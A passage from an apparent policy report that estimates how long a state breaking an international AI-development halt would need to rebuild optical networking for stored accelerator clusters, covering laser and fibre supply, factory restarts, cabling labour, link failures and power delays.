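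The "36 times" in the article's title is a seller's figure from the head of the optical business at STL, an Indian fibre maker, who was comparing AI data centres with racks of ordinary processors. Other figures suggest that the fibre shortage is milder than the laser shortage. By one estimate, North American demand will grow by 22 to 25 percent in 2026 and supply by 12 to 19 percent. Fibre prices have risen about 70 percent since 2021, from $3.70 to $6.30 per kilometre, but they were at a low point in 2021.

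As with lasers, the largest buyers have reserved much of the fibre supply. Meta signed a $6 billion agreement with Corning, the American glass company, and Nvidia invested $300 million in three new Corning plants. A manager at a leading fibre supplier told Nikkei Asia that data-centre clients had reserved all its capacity. He also had an interest as a seller, but the contracts support his account. Corning does not expect output from the new plants until 2027 or later.

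A restart would need little fibre. Each of the 49,152 links in the standard design has eight fibres, one for each lane in each direction. If the average link is 30 metres long, the total is:

49,152 × 8 × 0.03 km ≈ 11,800 km

At $6.30 per kilometre, the bare fibre would cost about $74,000. About 120 kilometres of 96-fibre telecom cable would contain enough, and a national telephone company might well have that much in stock. Technicians would have to cut the fibre to length and fit precise connectors, which makes finished cables far more expensive than bare fibre. Telecom fibre also suits only InP-based modules, because VCSELs need fibre with a wider core. But a determined state could probably solve either problem sooner than it could obtain scarce lasers.

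### Long-distance equipment

Some of the longest published waits are for equipment that a single-site cluster does not use. Links between cities use amplifiers and other equipment along the route, and *coherent* transceivers, which encode data in both the strength and the timing of the light waves. In November 2026, RETN reported waits of 12 to 15 months for optical-network equipment of this general kind. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, adds that some orders take up to 18 months and that prices have risen by about 50 percent since the start of the year.

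RETN buys this equipment, so it has no reason to exaggerate the shortage for the makers' benefit. But it also sells connections to data centres, and its advice that developers outside the usual hubs involve network operators two to five years ahead would bring it business earlier. It admits that some operators made their own position worse by postponing upgrades to save money.

Dell'Oro Group's *Optical Transport Equipment Market Forecast to Grow 16 Percent in 2026* (2026) predicted that demand for long-distance equipment would exceed supply that year. By the third quarter, suppliers were quoting delivery dates in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro*. The post also predicts that smaller telecom operators will have more trouble getting equipment than the large American cloud companies.

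A state that spread its training run over several cities would need long-distance links, but it could take over part of an existing network instead of building a new one. DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter run used only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between regions. Larger models would need more bandwidth, but a single long-distance fibre pair can carry many terabits per second.

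## Would today's waiting times apply to a state that breaks an agreement?

A halt to AI development would remove many of the orders that new buyers wait behind in 2026, so a state that broke the agreement might get its switches and transceivers much sooner than those buyers can. But it could wait longer if laser and module factories had closed during the halt or other countries refused to sell to it.

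### Queueing and making

An order's lead time is the time it waits its turn plus the time the factory takes to make it. For a factory at full capacity:

queueing time ≈ orders ahead of the buyer / the factory's rate of output

At its third-quarter rate of sales, the wafer maker AXT would need about nine quarters to fill its backlog of more than $500 million. The actual wait is probably shorter, because AXT's capacity is growing and some customers have ordered years ahead. Even so, most of the wait is time spent behind other orders, since growing a crystal and slicing it into wafers should take a couple of months at most.

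Makers of switches and transceivers rarely publish their production times. A rough estimate from the usual steps is:

| Step | Time without a queue |
|---|---|
| Silicon wafers for switch chips and DSPs | 3 to 4 months |
| Packaging and testing those chips | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Laser chips, including long test runs | 2 to 4 months |
| Circuit boards | About 6 weeks |
| Assembling and testing a switch | 2 to 4 weeks |
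| Assembling, aligning and testing a module | 1 to 3 weeks |

Factories can make the chips, lasers and boards at the same time, so a switch or module should take about four to six months to make from bare silicon, or several weeks if finished chips are in stock. This is consistent with the waits of one to three months that buyers of IT and optical equipment reported for the period before the shortage.

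Even forecasts that assume a continued build-out disagree about how long the shortages will last. Borecraft's *InP is the real chokepoint behind every 1.6T optical module* cites a mid-2025 McKinsey model that projected the supply of 800-gigabit modules would fall 40 to 60 percent short of demand through 2027. *The Laser Ceiling*, from the investor newsletter Nexus Finance, reports that the research firm LightCounting expected the laser shortage to ease meaningfully by the end of 2026. LightCounting's forecast looks optimistic given Lumentum's claim in October that it was sold out through early 2029.

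A halt could end the queue much faster, as the telecom collapse of 2001 did. In 2000, the network equipment maker Cisco was short of components and committed to large purchases to secure them. Its customers' orders then collapsed within months, and in 2001 it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Nvidia and the cloud companies have made similar commitments in 2026. If their contracts forced them to accept deliveries after a halt, they would have large stocks of unneeded parts, which a state could buy or take.

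### One restart against the world's output

A standard three-tier network needs about 2.5 modules of the 800-gigabit class per accelerator on its switches, so 100,000 accelerators need about 250,000 modules. That is 0.4 percent of the 63 million that TrendForce expects manufacturers to ship in 2026, or about a day and a half of output. This estimate assumes that the stored servers still have their own modules.

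Restarting every accelerator in the world would take about 50 million modules, or 80 percent of a year's output. This is based on a total of 20.2 million accelerators, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate from Epoch AI data in *How to Catch a GPU*. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. China may have more, but 1.12 million is a useful middle case, and restarting that many would take 2.8 million modules.

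The time to make these modules depends on how much of the industry is left:

| Output, compared with the 2026 forecast | 100,000 accelerators | 1.12 million | 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.5 days | 16 days | 10 months |
| A tenth | 2 weeks | 5 months | 8 years |
| A hundredth | 5 months | 4 years | 80 years |

These times apply only if the restarting states receive the whole output, and they leave out the months each module spends in production. Even so, the industry would have to shrink by well over 90 percent before its capacity seriously limited a single restart at this scale.

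If the agreement collapsed and every party restarted at once, the queue would return. States would compete for the same lasers and modules, and those with factories at home or in friendly countries would probably get theirs first. Estimates of breakout time usually concern one state acting alone, so they should not include this queue.

A state with H100 servers could also use slower modules, since a 400-gigabit module would suit an H100's network card. TrendForce expects shipments of 92 million transceivers in 2026, according to Electronics360's *The optical interconnect boom has a manufacturing problem* (2026). If that figure covers all speeds and the two forecasts otherwise count the same products, about 29 million would run below 800 gigabits per second, though not all of these would be fast enough.

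### If the factories stay open

Telecom operators and ordinary cloud companies would keep buying network equipment during a halt, as would data centres that run existing AI models, if the agreement allowed them to continue. Electronics360 reports that 26.5 million transceiver modules were shipped in 2023, before most of the AI build-out. If sales fell back to that level, 250,000 modules would be only three or four days of output, although many of the 2023 modules were too slow for a training network.

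Telecom demand alone would probably not keep the largest laser production lines busy. In Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, Lumentum's Michael Hurlston recalls telecom customers who bought lasers in the hundreds. AI customers now ask for hundreds of millions, according to Nexus Finance's account of the same talk. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the current capacity has no obvious customers outside AI.

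A halt that ended the big cloud companies' infrastructure spending would also hit China's module industry hard, even if China wanted to keep the factories open. TNW (2026) describes Eoptolink, the second-largest module maker, as dependent on that spending, which is roughly $700 billion a year. Overseas buyers, mainly American cloud companies, provide more than 90 percent of leading Chinese makers' revenue from 800-gigabit and faster modules, according to Counterpoint Research.

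Factories that stay open may also stop making the parts that old accelerators need. Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm, expects modules of 3.2 terabits per second to enter production in 2028. After a halt of ten years, a state with H100 servers might find plenty of modules on sale but few that work with its network cards. It could use switches that support both old and new speeds, or buy new network cards, but either would mean more parts to find and test.

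### If the AI lines close

After 2001, JDS Uniphase, then one of the largest makers of optical components, cut its workforce from nearly 29,000 to fewer than 10,000 in about two years and closed many of its sites. Part of the company later became Lumentum. Corning mothballed a large fibre plant in North Carolina and reopened it several years later. The industry shrank drastically, but it could still make lasers and fibre.

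In 2024, by contrast, Lumentum was investing heavily in InP capacity because it expected demand to surge, even though it reported a sharp fall in annual sales and a net loss of close to $550 million, according to *Lumentum builds InP laser chip capacity for future growth* (2024). Manufacturers will often pay to keep a factory through a bad year, but they would have much less reason to do so during an AI halt with no end date. If the agreement set a fixed period of restraint, as Finke recommends, some companies might mothball their lines instead of dismantling them.

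Restarting a closed production line requires working equipment, trained staff and requalification, which means testing the new output until customers trust it. In 2007, the laser maker Finisar finished moving an entire production line for VCSELs, the lasers used in the shortest optical links, to another site. *Developments at Finisar AOC* (Guenter, Mathes et al., 2008) reports that the company had to revalidate its models of the lasers' reliability, even though the product was established and Finisar had kept supplying customers during the move. A line that had stood idle for years would presumably need at least as much testing.

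Lumentum's factory in Greensboro, North Carolina, gives some idea of how long it takes to build up a modern InP line inside an existing plant. COHR Research's *InP EML process and Sherman TX 6-inch fab*, a set of unsigned notes, puts the refitting and qualification of the line in 2026 and 2027, with production increasing toward mid-2028. The source is weak, but the schedule of about two years fits Hurlston's estimate that converting a plant takes half as long as building one.

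Waiting for new equipment could delay a restart if a company had scrapped its old machines. Veeco, an American maker of machines for laser factories, had received orders worth more than $250 million by May 2026, according to Electronics360. It planned to begin deliveries that year and increase them significantly in 2027. This wait, too, is partly due to other buyers' orders being filled first. After a wave of factory closures, many used machines would be for sale.

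A single restart would need a very small part of a laser factory's capacity. At 24 lasers per accelerator, an all-EML network for 100,000 accelerators takes 2.4 million lasers, or 480 three-inch wafers if each yields 5,000 good lasers. A small line that finished 20 wafers a week could make them in about six months. Telecom companies would still need InP lasers during a halt, so at least a few such lines would probably keep running. A state without one would have to persuade or pay a foreign owner to make the lasers, or build its own line.

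Switch chips would be less of a problem in this scenario. TSMC makes them on the same kinds of production lines as processors for phones and computers, so those lines would stay open even without AI customers. The designers would need to keep their chip designs and the masks that print them, and TSMC would need to keep running a suitable process.

### Priority orders and civilian equipment

A government does not have to wait behind other customers. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require American companies to fill its national-security orders first. China's government has at least as much influence over its own manufacturers. Neither government can require this of a factory abroad, although both could put pressure on the companies that own it.

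Large companies have already paid for priority access to parts. Nexus Finance describes Nvidia's rights to future capacity at Lumentum and Coherent as effectively an option to jump the queue. A state could get parts without any increase in production if Nvidia or a cloud company gave it some of the parts it had reserved.

A state could also get modules from civilian data centres, even if every module factory closed. The 250,000 modules needed for a restart are 0.3 percent of the roughly 87 million 800-gigabit-class modules in TrendForce's figures for 2025 and 2026. Unless the agreement removed the rest from use, many would still be in AI data centres that run existing models, or lying unused in halls whose accelerators had gone into storage.

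One large cloud company could probably supply the 250,000 transceivers needed. Nexus Finance reports that Amazon buys about 5.5 million a year and Meta 10 to 12 million. These are second-hand estimates that include slower modules, but 250,000 is less than three weeks of Amazon's purchases. If technicians needed five minutes to remove and check each module, 100 people working eight hours a day would finish in about 26 days.

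Taking equipment from a running data centre would slow down or stop some online services. Operators would notice at once, so a state that wanted to keep its breakout secret might avoid it. The modules would also come from several makers and would not all match the same switches. Cloud companies' Ethernet switches could also be used, after some tuning for training traffic. China and the United States both have large cloud industries, but a smaller state with stored accelerators might have few suitable data centres.

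A state may find it easiest to buy the parts before leaving the agreement. At the price of $879 per module given in *Opus*, 250,000 modules cost about $220 million. In 2026, such an order would be hard to distinguish from ordinary demand. If the industry shrank to a hundredth of its forecast size, the same order would be about 40 percent of a year's output, and other governments would be much more likely to hear of it. Secret purchases would therefore be harder if the industry declined, even though more surplus equipment would be on the market.

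### What could each country make for itself?

If other states answered a breakout with a trade embargo, the queue would matter less than whether the state could make each part itself. For the United States and China, the position is roughly this:

| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Indium and InP wafers | Little at home; relies on Japanese makers and AXT's plants in China | Refines about 70% of indium and hosts AXT's plants |
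| Fast lasers | Coherent makes them in Texas; Lumentum makes many in Japan | Relies on foreign makers for most of the fastest |
| DSPs | Designs the leading ones; TSMC makes them in Taiwan | Relies on American designs for the fastest |
| Finished modules | Small output at home | The largest makers, with some assembly in Southeast Asia |
| Switch chips | Designs most of them; TSMC makes them | Has its own designs and can probably make them |
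| Finished switches | Leading brands; much of the assembly is abroad | Several makers at home |

Module assembly is the clearest weakness on the American side. According to Cignal AI, companies headquartered in China earn roughly 60 percent of revenue from optical components for data centres. Innolight, one of these companies, took in $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $81 million for Applied Optoelectronics, an American maker. Cignal AI considers assembly, testing and qualified capacity harder to expand than laser production, and thinks that Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer outside China, would need years to replace the three largest Chinese suppliers. *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, a blog post by the parts distributor Fusion Worldwide, cites a shorter estimate from Counterpoint that Western suppliers would need 12 to 24 months to absorb the Chinese volume.

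Vallo, by contrast, treats laser production as the main bottleneck. The two views are compatible because he is explaining a worldwide shortage, while Cignal AI is considering what would happen if Chinese modules disappeared from the American market.

Both estimates concern the whole American build-out, and a restart is far smaller. At $410 to $690 per module, Applied Optoelectronics' revenue for that quarter would equal about 117,000 to 198,000 modules. At that pace, this small company would need four to six months to make 250,000. It doesn't make all its modules in the United States, and some of its revenue may come from other products, but a single restart would not require the country to replace Innolight.

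China could assemble the modules much faster. Huagong Tech, the parent of HG Genuine, aims to ship 13 to 15 million AI modules in 2026, according to China Daily. At that rate, 250,000 modules would take about a week. The company says customers have booked its whole output of 800-gigabit and faster modules through the fourth quarter. A private buyer would therefore have to wait, but Beijing could presumably put its own order first. Beijing would have less direct control over Chinese companies' factories in Thailand, which often do the final assembly for American customers.

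China would have more trouble getting lasers and DSPs. It could draw on its module makers' stocks, use slower domestic parts, or take working modules from civilian networks. These options would probably be enough for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, since Chinese makers hold parts for millions of modules at a time. Restarting a million or more accelerators during an embargo would be much harder.

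For the United States, the equivalent problem is raw material. The price of a six-inch InP wafer has risen from about $1,400 to $5,000 since China introduced its export controls, according to Borecraft's *China’s InP export trickle leaves the AI optics bottleneck intact*. The increase hardly matters, because if a wafer yields 20,000 lasers, four times as many as a three-inch one, the wafer cost per laser has risen only from 7 cents to 25. A complete stop to exports would matter more, but Japanese makers could supply the few hundred wafers that a restart needs if Japan was willing.

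A trade cut-off would also hurt the country that imposed it. Cignal AI expects that China could answer American restrictions by withholding rare earths and parts such as optical isolators, which protect lasers from reflected light, and compares the situation to mutually assured destruction. That threat discourages both sides from taking restrictions too far during the build-out, but one side might accept the harm if the other had broken an AI agreement.

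### The American restriction on Chinese modules

Reuters reported on 4 August 2026 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was drafting a ban on new Chinese transceiver models. Officials wanted it in force by the end of the year, but warned that they might change or drop it. Within days, Innolight's shares fell 10 percent and Coherent's rose 17 percent, according to ChinaTalk's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*. As of late November, the United States had not adopted the ban.

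The FCC would act through its Covered List, a register of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. Equipment on the list cannot get the new authorisations needed for import or sale. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026), dated 25 November, names drones, routers, power inverters and advanced robots as the recent additions, but not transceivers. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* also describes the measure as still only a possibility.

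Under a related rule in effect since 13 October, the FCC refuses authorisation to products with certain electronic components from companies on its Covered List. It has blocked two products that contained parts from a Huawei subsidiary, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). The rule does not apply to the largest Chinese transceiver makers, because they are not on the list.

Cignal AI doubted in August that the ban would happen. It noted that the Trump administration had exempted optical modules from tariffs the year before, and had shelved other limits on Chinese data-centre equipment after a trade truce. According to I-Connect007, TrendForce thought it was too early to call the draft a comprehensive ban, because nobody outside the government knew what would count as a new model or a Chinese manufacturer.

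Even if the FCC adopts the ban, American companies would probably keep the modules they have and could still import models that are already authorised. Mondaq's *The FCC's Covered List* explains that earlier entries for whole categories of equipment work this way. Manufacturers can also apply for exemptions if they present a plan to move production to the United States. Steptoe reports that the FCC now approves these exemptions in 24 days on average.

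The ban would affect a later breakout mainly through the factories that companies built in response. Several years of restrictions could give the United States much more capacity to make modules, at home or in friendly countries, and leave Chinese makers with fewer foreign customers. The United States could then rebuild a network faster than a 2026 estimate of self-sufficiency would suggest, and China might rebuild more slowly than estimated if some of its factories had closed.

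## How many months would a missing network add?

For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a missing network would probably delay a restart by no more than seven months if the state could fetch its old equipment, take some from civilian data centres or place a priority order. The delay would exceed a year only if the factories had closed and the state had no civilian equipment to take. If the state had to wait a year for electricity anyway, only this last case would delay the restart further. These estimates rest on a few documented builds and several guesses.

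### Two tracks and a finish

A state can look for switches and transceivers while it restores power and cooling and brings its servers out of storage. It can also lay the cables before the power is on, since that takes many technicians but hardly any electricity. Only testing has to wait until everything is in place. This gives a slightly more exact version of the earlier formula for restart time:

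restart time = the longer of O and (F + C), plus T

- O is the time until power, cooling and servers are ready.
- F is the time until the network parts reach the hall.
- C is the time to install and connect them.
- T is the time for testing and repairs.

If the fabric is still in place, F and C are zero and the restart takes O + T. A missing fabric adds F + C − O, or nothing if F + C is less than O.

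Testing time cancels out only if a rebuilt network is as quick to test as an old one. New cabling usually has more faults, so the formula may underestimate the delay by a few weeks.

### How long large clusters take to build

The best-known fast build is xAI's Colossus in Memphis. NVIDIA (2024) claims that it and xAI built the facility and installed the first 100,000 accelerators in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. However, training can begin on a small part of a cluster, and NVIDIA did not report how many accelerators were running by then. xAI also used a former appliance factory, so it did not have to put up a building. According to *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a blog post by the installation company Introl, a second 100,000 accelerators took another 92 days.

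Most builds are slower. In NVIDIA's account of a project for the Japanese company SoftBank, installing a system of about 8,000 accelerators typically takes more than six months, and NVIDIA's specialists could cut this to three weeks. The three-week figure comes from an internal estimate of how much customers could save, so it is weaker evidence than a measured build. Lambda, an American cloud company, delivered a cluster of thousands of accelerators in 90 days, including less than ten days of validation and stress tests. Some equipment took longer than 90 days to arrive, so Lambda had to secure it before the customer settled the specifications.

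The research group Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. This period covers interior work, racks and network integration. Epoch uses it as a default for many sites, and estimates a later date if satellite images show that cooling or power is not ready.

The largest sites of 2026 take even longer, but mostly because of construction and power. Quartz (2026) reported that five gigawatt-scale data centres were due that year, and that Colossus 2 had the fastest schedule, reaching a gigawatt in 12 months. A state that has kept its old data hall would skip most of the construction and power work.

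The network may well be the hardest part to get running quickly. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest clusters have hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables, and that a noticeable share of them do not work at first. Dust from the building site can get into a connector and make a link fail, drop out now and then, or produce too many errors. The paper comes from NVIDIA, which sells a remedy, but other builders describe similar trouble. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of openly published models, describes an initial testing period on both training clusters in which the team found badly seated cables and other faults.

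### How long the cabling takes

The standard three-tier network has three links per accelerator, so 100,000 accelerators need 300,000 links. If a technician needs ten minutes to lay, label and connect each one, the work takes 50,000 hours. Cleaning and inspecting the 600,000 fibre ends at two minutes each takes another 20,000 hours. A team of 200 people working eight hours a day would finish in about 44 days, and a team of 300 in about 29.

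Ten minutes of work per accelerator is an assumption, and probably a cautious one. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters* claims that an experienced crew of two connects the fibre for a 72-accelerator rack in 2.8 hours on average, or less than five minutes of work each accelerator. Introl sells this kind of work, and the figure seems to cover only the cables at the rack. NVIDIA claims its specialists can install thousands of accelerators per day. At 3,000 a day, 100,000 would take 33 days.

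These times depend on having cables with factory-fitted connectors. Introl's crew would need 7.5 hours per rack instead of 2.8 if it had to make the cables on site. A state that used ordinary telecom fibre would have to splice (fuse) each fibre to a short piece that already has a connector. Corning says that splicing a cable of 1,728 fibres takes 19 hours if the fibres come in flat ribbons of 12, and 115 hours if they are loose. The 300,000 links contain 2.4 million fibres, each with two ends to splice. If Corning's times are for one technician and one end of the cable, 200 people would need 33 days to splice them all with ribbons, or 200 days with loose fibre.

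Corning's *Hyperscale Data Center Installation Race* describes a field trial at a Canadian data centre, where the same crew installed cable with and without factory-fitted connectors along the same route between two buildings. It reports that the factory-fitted connectors made the job 69 percent faster. It also gives an overall saving of 45 percent, but doesn't make clear why the two figures differ. Corning makes the faster product, and the trial covered only two runs of it.

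The estimate below uses one to three months for cabling. Finishing in one month would require about 300 technicians and factory-made cables. Three months is close to the 92 days that the second half of Colossus took, and those 92 days also included installing the accelerators.

### How often links fail

The simplest way to estimate failures in a large cluster is to divide the average life of one link by the number of links. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for 100,000 accelerators whose links to the first switch each last five years on average:

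43,800 hours / 100,000 ≈ 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes

If links lasted five years, as assumed here, a training run would barely start before a link stopped it. Real links seem to last much longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057 percent of Alibaba's links between network cards and switches failed each month. At that rate, 100,000 links would have 57 failures a month, or one every 13 hours. Alibaba's count may leave out brief dropouts, known as link flaps, which are more common than lasting failures.

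Meta's rate for Llama 3 falls between these two. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 accelerators. Switches and cables caused 35 of them, or 8.4 percent, and network cards caused another seven. Faults in the accelerators caused nearly 59 percent. If switch and cable failures grow in proportion to cluster size, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about four a day.

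Other operators report similar shares. *SHIFT* (2025) attributes 15.8 percent of training failures at Alibaba to network cards and optics, and 8.3 percent of failures in Microsoft Azure's InfiniBand clusters to the network. The network therefore probably causes between a twelfth and a sixth of interruptions. A cluster can keep training despite these interruptions. Meta's run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training and needed significant manual intervention only three times.

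Newer networks stop far less often when a link fails. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes one used by OpenAI and Microsoft. Each network card splits its connection among four or eight separate planes and spreads its data over more than a hundred paths. When a packet goes missing, the card stops using the path it took within microseconds and sends the data another way. During a run on 75,000 accelerators, four switches in the upper tier needed rebooting, with almost no effect on training. In a run on 50,000, one faulty transceiver cut the speed by about a quarter for a minute.

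A restart can begin before every network link works. OpenAI started the 75,000-accelerator run without first giving the network cards a list of broken links between switches. Within a couple of minutes, the cards had detected and stopped using most of them. Khashab and colleagues report that in NVIDIA's comparable system, delays rose by only 7 percent when 10 percent of the links between switches were down. Both accounts come from companies with a stake in the technology, but OpenAI has at least used its version to train its own leading models.

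A state with older accelerators might not get this benefit. Araujo and colleagues list the network cards that support their method, and the ConnectX-7 in a standard H100 server is not among them. Khashab and colleagues found that speed on an older network could fall by more than the lost capacity. Technicians would then have to repair more links before training could start.

Finding the bad links is quick. *SuperBench* (2024) describes a way to test many links at once, so a scan takes about the same time on a large cluster as on a small one. Repairs and replacements take longer. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a new cluster of thousands of accelerators whose operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, but it does not give the time this took. If that rate is per server, a cluster of 12,500 servers would start with 250 failures a day and end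 with about 12. One to two months for testing and repair seems reasonable for a cluster of this size, since Lambda needed less than ten days for a smaller one.

### What storage does to the equipment

All these failure rates come from equipment in use, so they are a poor guide to how many parts would work after five or ten years on a shelf, where different things wear out.

*Transceivers* should keep fairly well in storage. Their lasers age mainly from current and heat while they run, so a module that is off loses little of its working life. Moisture is the greater risk, since it can corrode the laser or its contacts. Data sheets commonly permit storage from about −40 to 85 °C, and standard qualification tests expose parts to weeks or months of heat and damp. These limits and tests are evidence that a dry, cool depot would do little harm, but they don't show what fraction of modules would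 work after a decade.

*Fibre and connectors* are more likely to suffer from handling than from age. Glass fibre lasts for decades in buried telephone cables. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) explains that dust drifting through the light path of a plug-in module can cause a link flap. Workers who pull out 300,000 cables in a hurry will leave some ends uncapped and bend some cables too sharply. Plugging and unplugging does much less damage, and a cable needs only a few pluggings to go into storage and back. *The Apache Point Observatory Galactic Evolution Experiment (APOGEE) Spectrographs* (2019) reports that a part in a common type of multi-fibre connector at an American observatory broke after about 10,000 pluggings, ten times the design life.

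Switches contain more parts that age without power. Some capacitors in their power supplies lose part of their insulating layer over several years and can fail when switched on at full voltage. The grease in fans can harden, and small clock batteries run down. Flash memory slowly loses its charge, so a switch might need its software reloaded. None of these faults is difficult to repair, but a large cluster has thousands of switches, and its operators would need the right spare parts.

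*Software and support* could be a bigger problem than any of the hardware. Switches, network cards and transceivers each run their own software, and some versions do not work together. A state can avoid most of these conflicts by keeping copies of all the software the cluster was running when it shut down, along with its settings and licences. Relying on the makers for help would be unwise. Cisco, for example, normally ends support five years after it stops selling a product, and a foreign maker might refuse to help a state that had just broken an agreement.

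Spares would cover a moderate number of failures. The switches for 100,000 accelerators need about 250,000 modules, so a failure rate of 2 to 10 percent after storage would mean replacing 5,000 to 25,000 of them. These rates are guesses. Even at 10 percent, a state with newer equipment could leave many of the failed links between switches unrepaired. It would need to restore the links to the servers first, and could do so with working modules taken from the upper tiers of the network.

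### Four cases for 100,000 accelerators

The estimates below assume that the state has stored complete servers, including their network cards and modules, and kept its hall, with cooling equipment and a grid connection. They also assume that it has made no secret preparations and needs a standard network of 800-gigabit switches, about 3,900 in all. All times are in months.

| Assumption | Low | High | Basis |
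|---|---|---|---|
| Power, cooling and servers ready | 2 | 2 | Judgement |
| Parts fetched from another depot | 0.5 | 2 | Judgement |
| Parts made to a priority order | 2 | 6 | Estimated production times |
| Parts taken from civilian data centres | 1 | 3 | About a month of removal work, plus a margin |
| Parts from reopened factories | 15 | 30 | 9 to 24 months to reopen a laser line, then 6 to make the lasers |
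| Installing and connecting | 1 | 3 | Labour estimate; second half of Colossus |
| Testing and repairs | 1 | 2 | Lambda's tests, scaled up by judgement |

The 24-month estimate for a laser line is based on the rough schedule of Lumentum's plant in Greensboro. The nine-month estimate is a guess that assumes the owner had mothballed the line carefully and its staff were still available.

| What happened to the fabric | Network connected after | Restart after | Added delay |
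|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | Already connected | 3–4 | None |
| Sealed in another depot | 1.5–5 | 3–7 | 0–3 |
| Destroyed, replaced by priority order | 3–9 | 4–11 | 1–7 |
| Destroyed, factories closed, civilian equipment available | 2–6 | 3–8 | 0–4 |
| Destroyed, factories closed, no civilian equipment | 16–33 | 17–35 | 14–31 |

If the network fabric is *in place*, the state only has to return the servers to their old positions, plug them in and test everything. The three to four months are spent entirely on other work.

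A *sealed depot* adds little delay. The switches and modules weigh perhaps 200 tonnes and the cables a few hundred more, so a few dozen lorries could move everything within days. Most of the delay comes from reconnecting the equipment. The high estimate also allows time to find replacements for parts that fail after storage. The delay would be longer if the depot were in another country that refused to return the equipment, because the state would then have to treat it as destroyed.

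A *priority order* takes longer, and the range of the estimate depends mostly on whether the makers have finished chips in stock. The estimate assumes that the government can put its order ahead of all others. If it had to wait as long as an ordinary new customer, plausibly 12 to 15 months in 2026, the added delay would be 11 to 16 months.

*Closed factories* matter much less if civilian equipment is still available. Taking apart civilian data centres could be faster than ordering new parts. If that equipment is also gone or incompatible, the state has to reopen a laser production line or persuade someone abroad to make the parts, and the delay grows to one to three years. This is the least certain row in the table because hardly anyone has restarted a laser factory after years of closure, so the delay could fall outside that range.

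A state could lower most of these numbers by accepting a simpler network. If it trained in about 20 loosely connected groups of 5,000 accelerators, each group would need only two tiers of switches, which would cut the links from 300,000 to about 200,000 and the cabling work by a third. The two-tier design that Araujo and colleagues describe also needs a third fewer optics, and it keeps all the accelerators in one full-speed network, but it works only with network cards that support it.

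Every delay in the table assumes that power, cooling and servers take two months. Each extra month they take shortens the delay from the network by a month, until it reaches zero. A priority order for the network would add at most three months if the state had stored bare boards and needed six months to rebuild its servers, and up to eight months if everything else were ready in one month.

### If power is the slowest input

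The estimates so far assume that the grid connection is still available. A state that had given it to another user would first have to reclaim it.

A new grid connection can take far longer. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* cites an average wait of four years in the United States in 2026, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Private developers wait this long for a utility to study the grid and build new lines. A government in a hurry could probably get power sooner by bringing in generators, as xAI did when it ran much of Colossus on mobile gas turbines while it waited for the grid.

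If power takes 12 months instead of two, the results change considerably:

| What happened to the fabric | Restart after | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 13–14 | None |
| Sealed in another depot | 13–14 | None |
| Destroyed, replaced by priority order | 13–14 | None |
| Destroyed, factories closed, civilian equipment available | 13–14 | None |
| Destroyed, factories closed, no civilian equipment | 17–35 | 4–21 |

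In all but the last row, technicians finish the cabling before the power arrives. If the power takes four years to arrive, even a network from reopened factories would be ready in time.

Replacing a lost building would also take longer than getting network parts through a priority order, so the missing network would add no further delay unless the state could use an existing factory or warehouse, as xAI did. Electrical Contractor gives 18 to 24 months for building the shell of an American data centre, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years for a complete data centre.

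A state that had only half the power it needed at first could test the cluster in sections and start training on half of it. At SoftBank, a power shortage meant the installers had to run some tests outside working hours.

### Starting with part of the network

Large data centres often open in phases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would begin operating in March 2026 and be complete in September 2027, 18 months later. A state whose switches and transceivers arrived in batches could restart its stored accelerators in phases too.

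Suppose a training run needs 300,000 accelerator-months of work, or three months on 100,000 accelerators. Network parts for 20,000 accelerators arrive at the end of each month from the third to the seventh, and each batch takes two months to connect and test. If the state waits for all the parts, it starts training at month nine and finishes at month 12. If it starts with the first batch, the run goes like this:

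| End of month | Accelerators running from then on | Accelerator-months completed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 6 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 7 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 8 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 300,000 |

The state starts four months earlier and finishes two months earlier. The example assumes that accelerators are equally useful whenever they join. DeepMind's test of adding groups partway through suggests this is roughly true, but only for a small model, so the state might lose some of the two months in practice.

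A breakout time has to come with a cluster size for the same reason. In this example, the state has 20,000 accelerators running after five months and 100,000 after nine. Both count as a restart, and even the smaller cluster has more than the roughly 16,000 accelerators Meta used to train Llama 3.

Batches help only if they contain the right mixture of parts. Switches for 60,000 accelerators are of little use if there are only enough transceivers for 10,000. When some networking parts for SoftBank's first cluster caused connection trouble, the installers took replacements from the second cluster and finished the first on schedule. A state with several half-complete networks could likewise combine them into one that works, so removing a fraction of the parts from every site would delay its first cluster much less than the total number of missing parts suggests.

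## Can an agreement define and count networking equipment?

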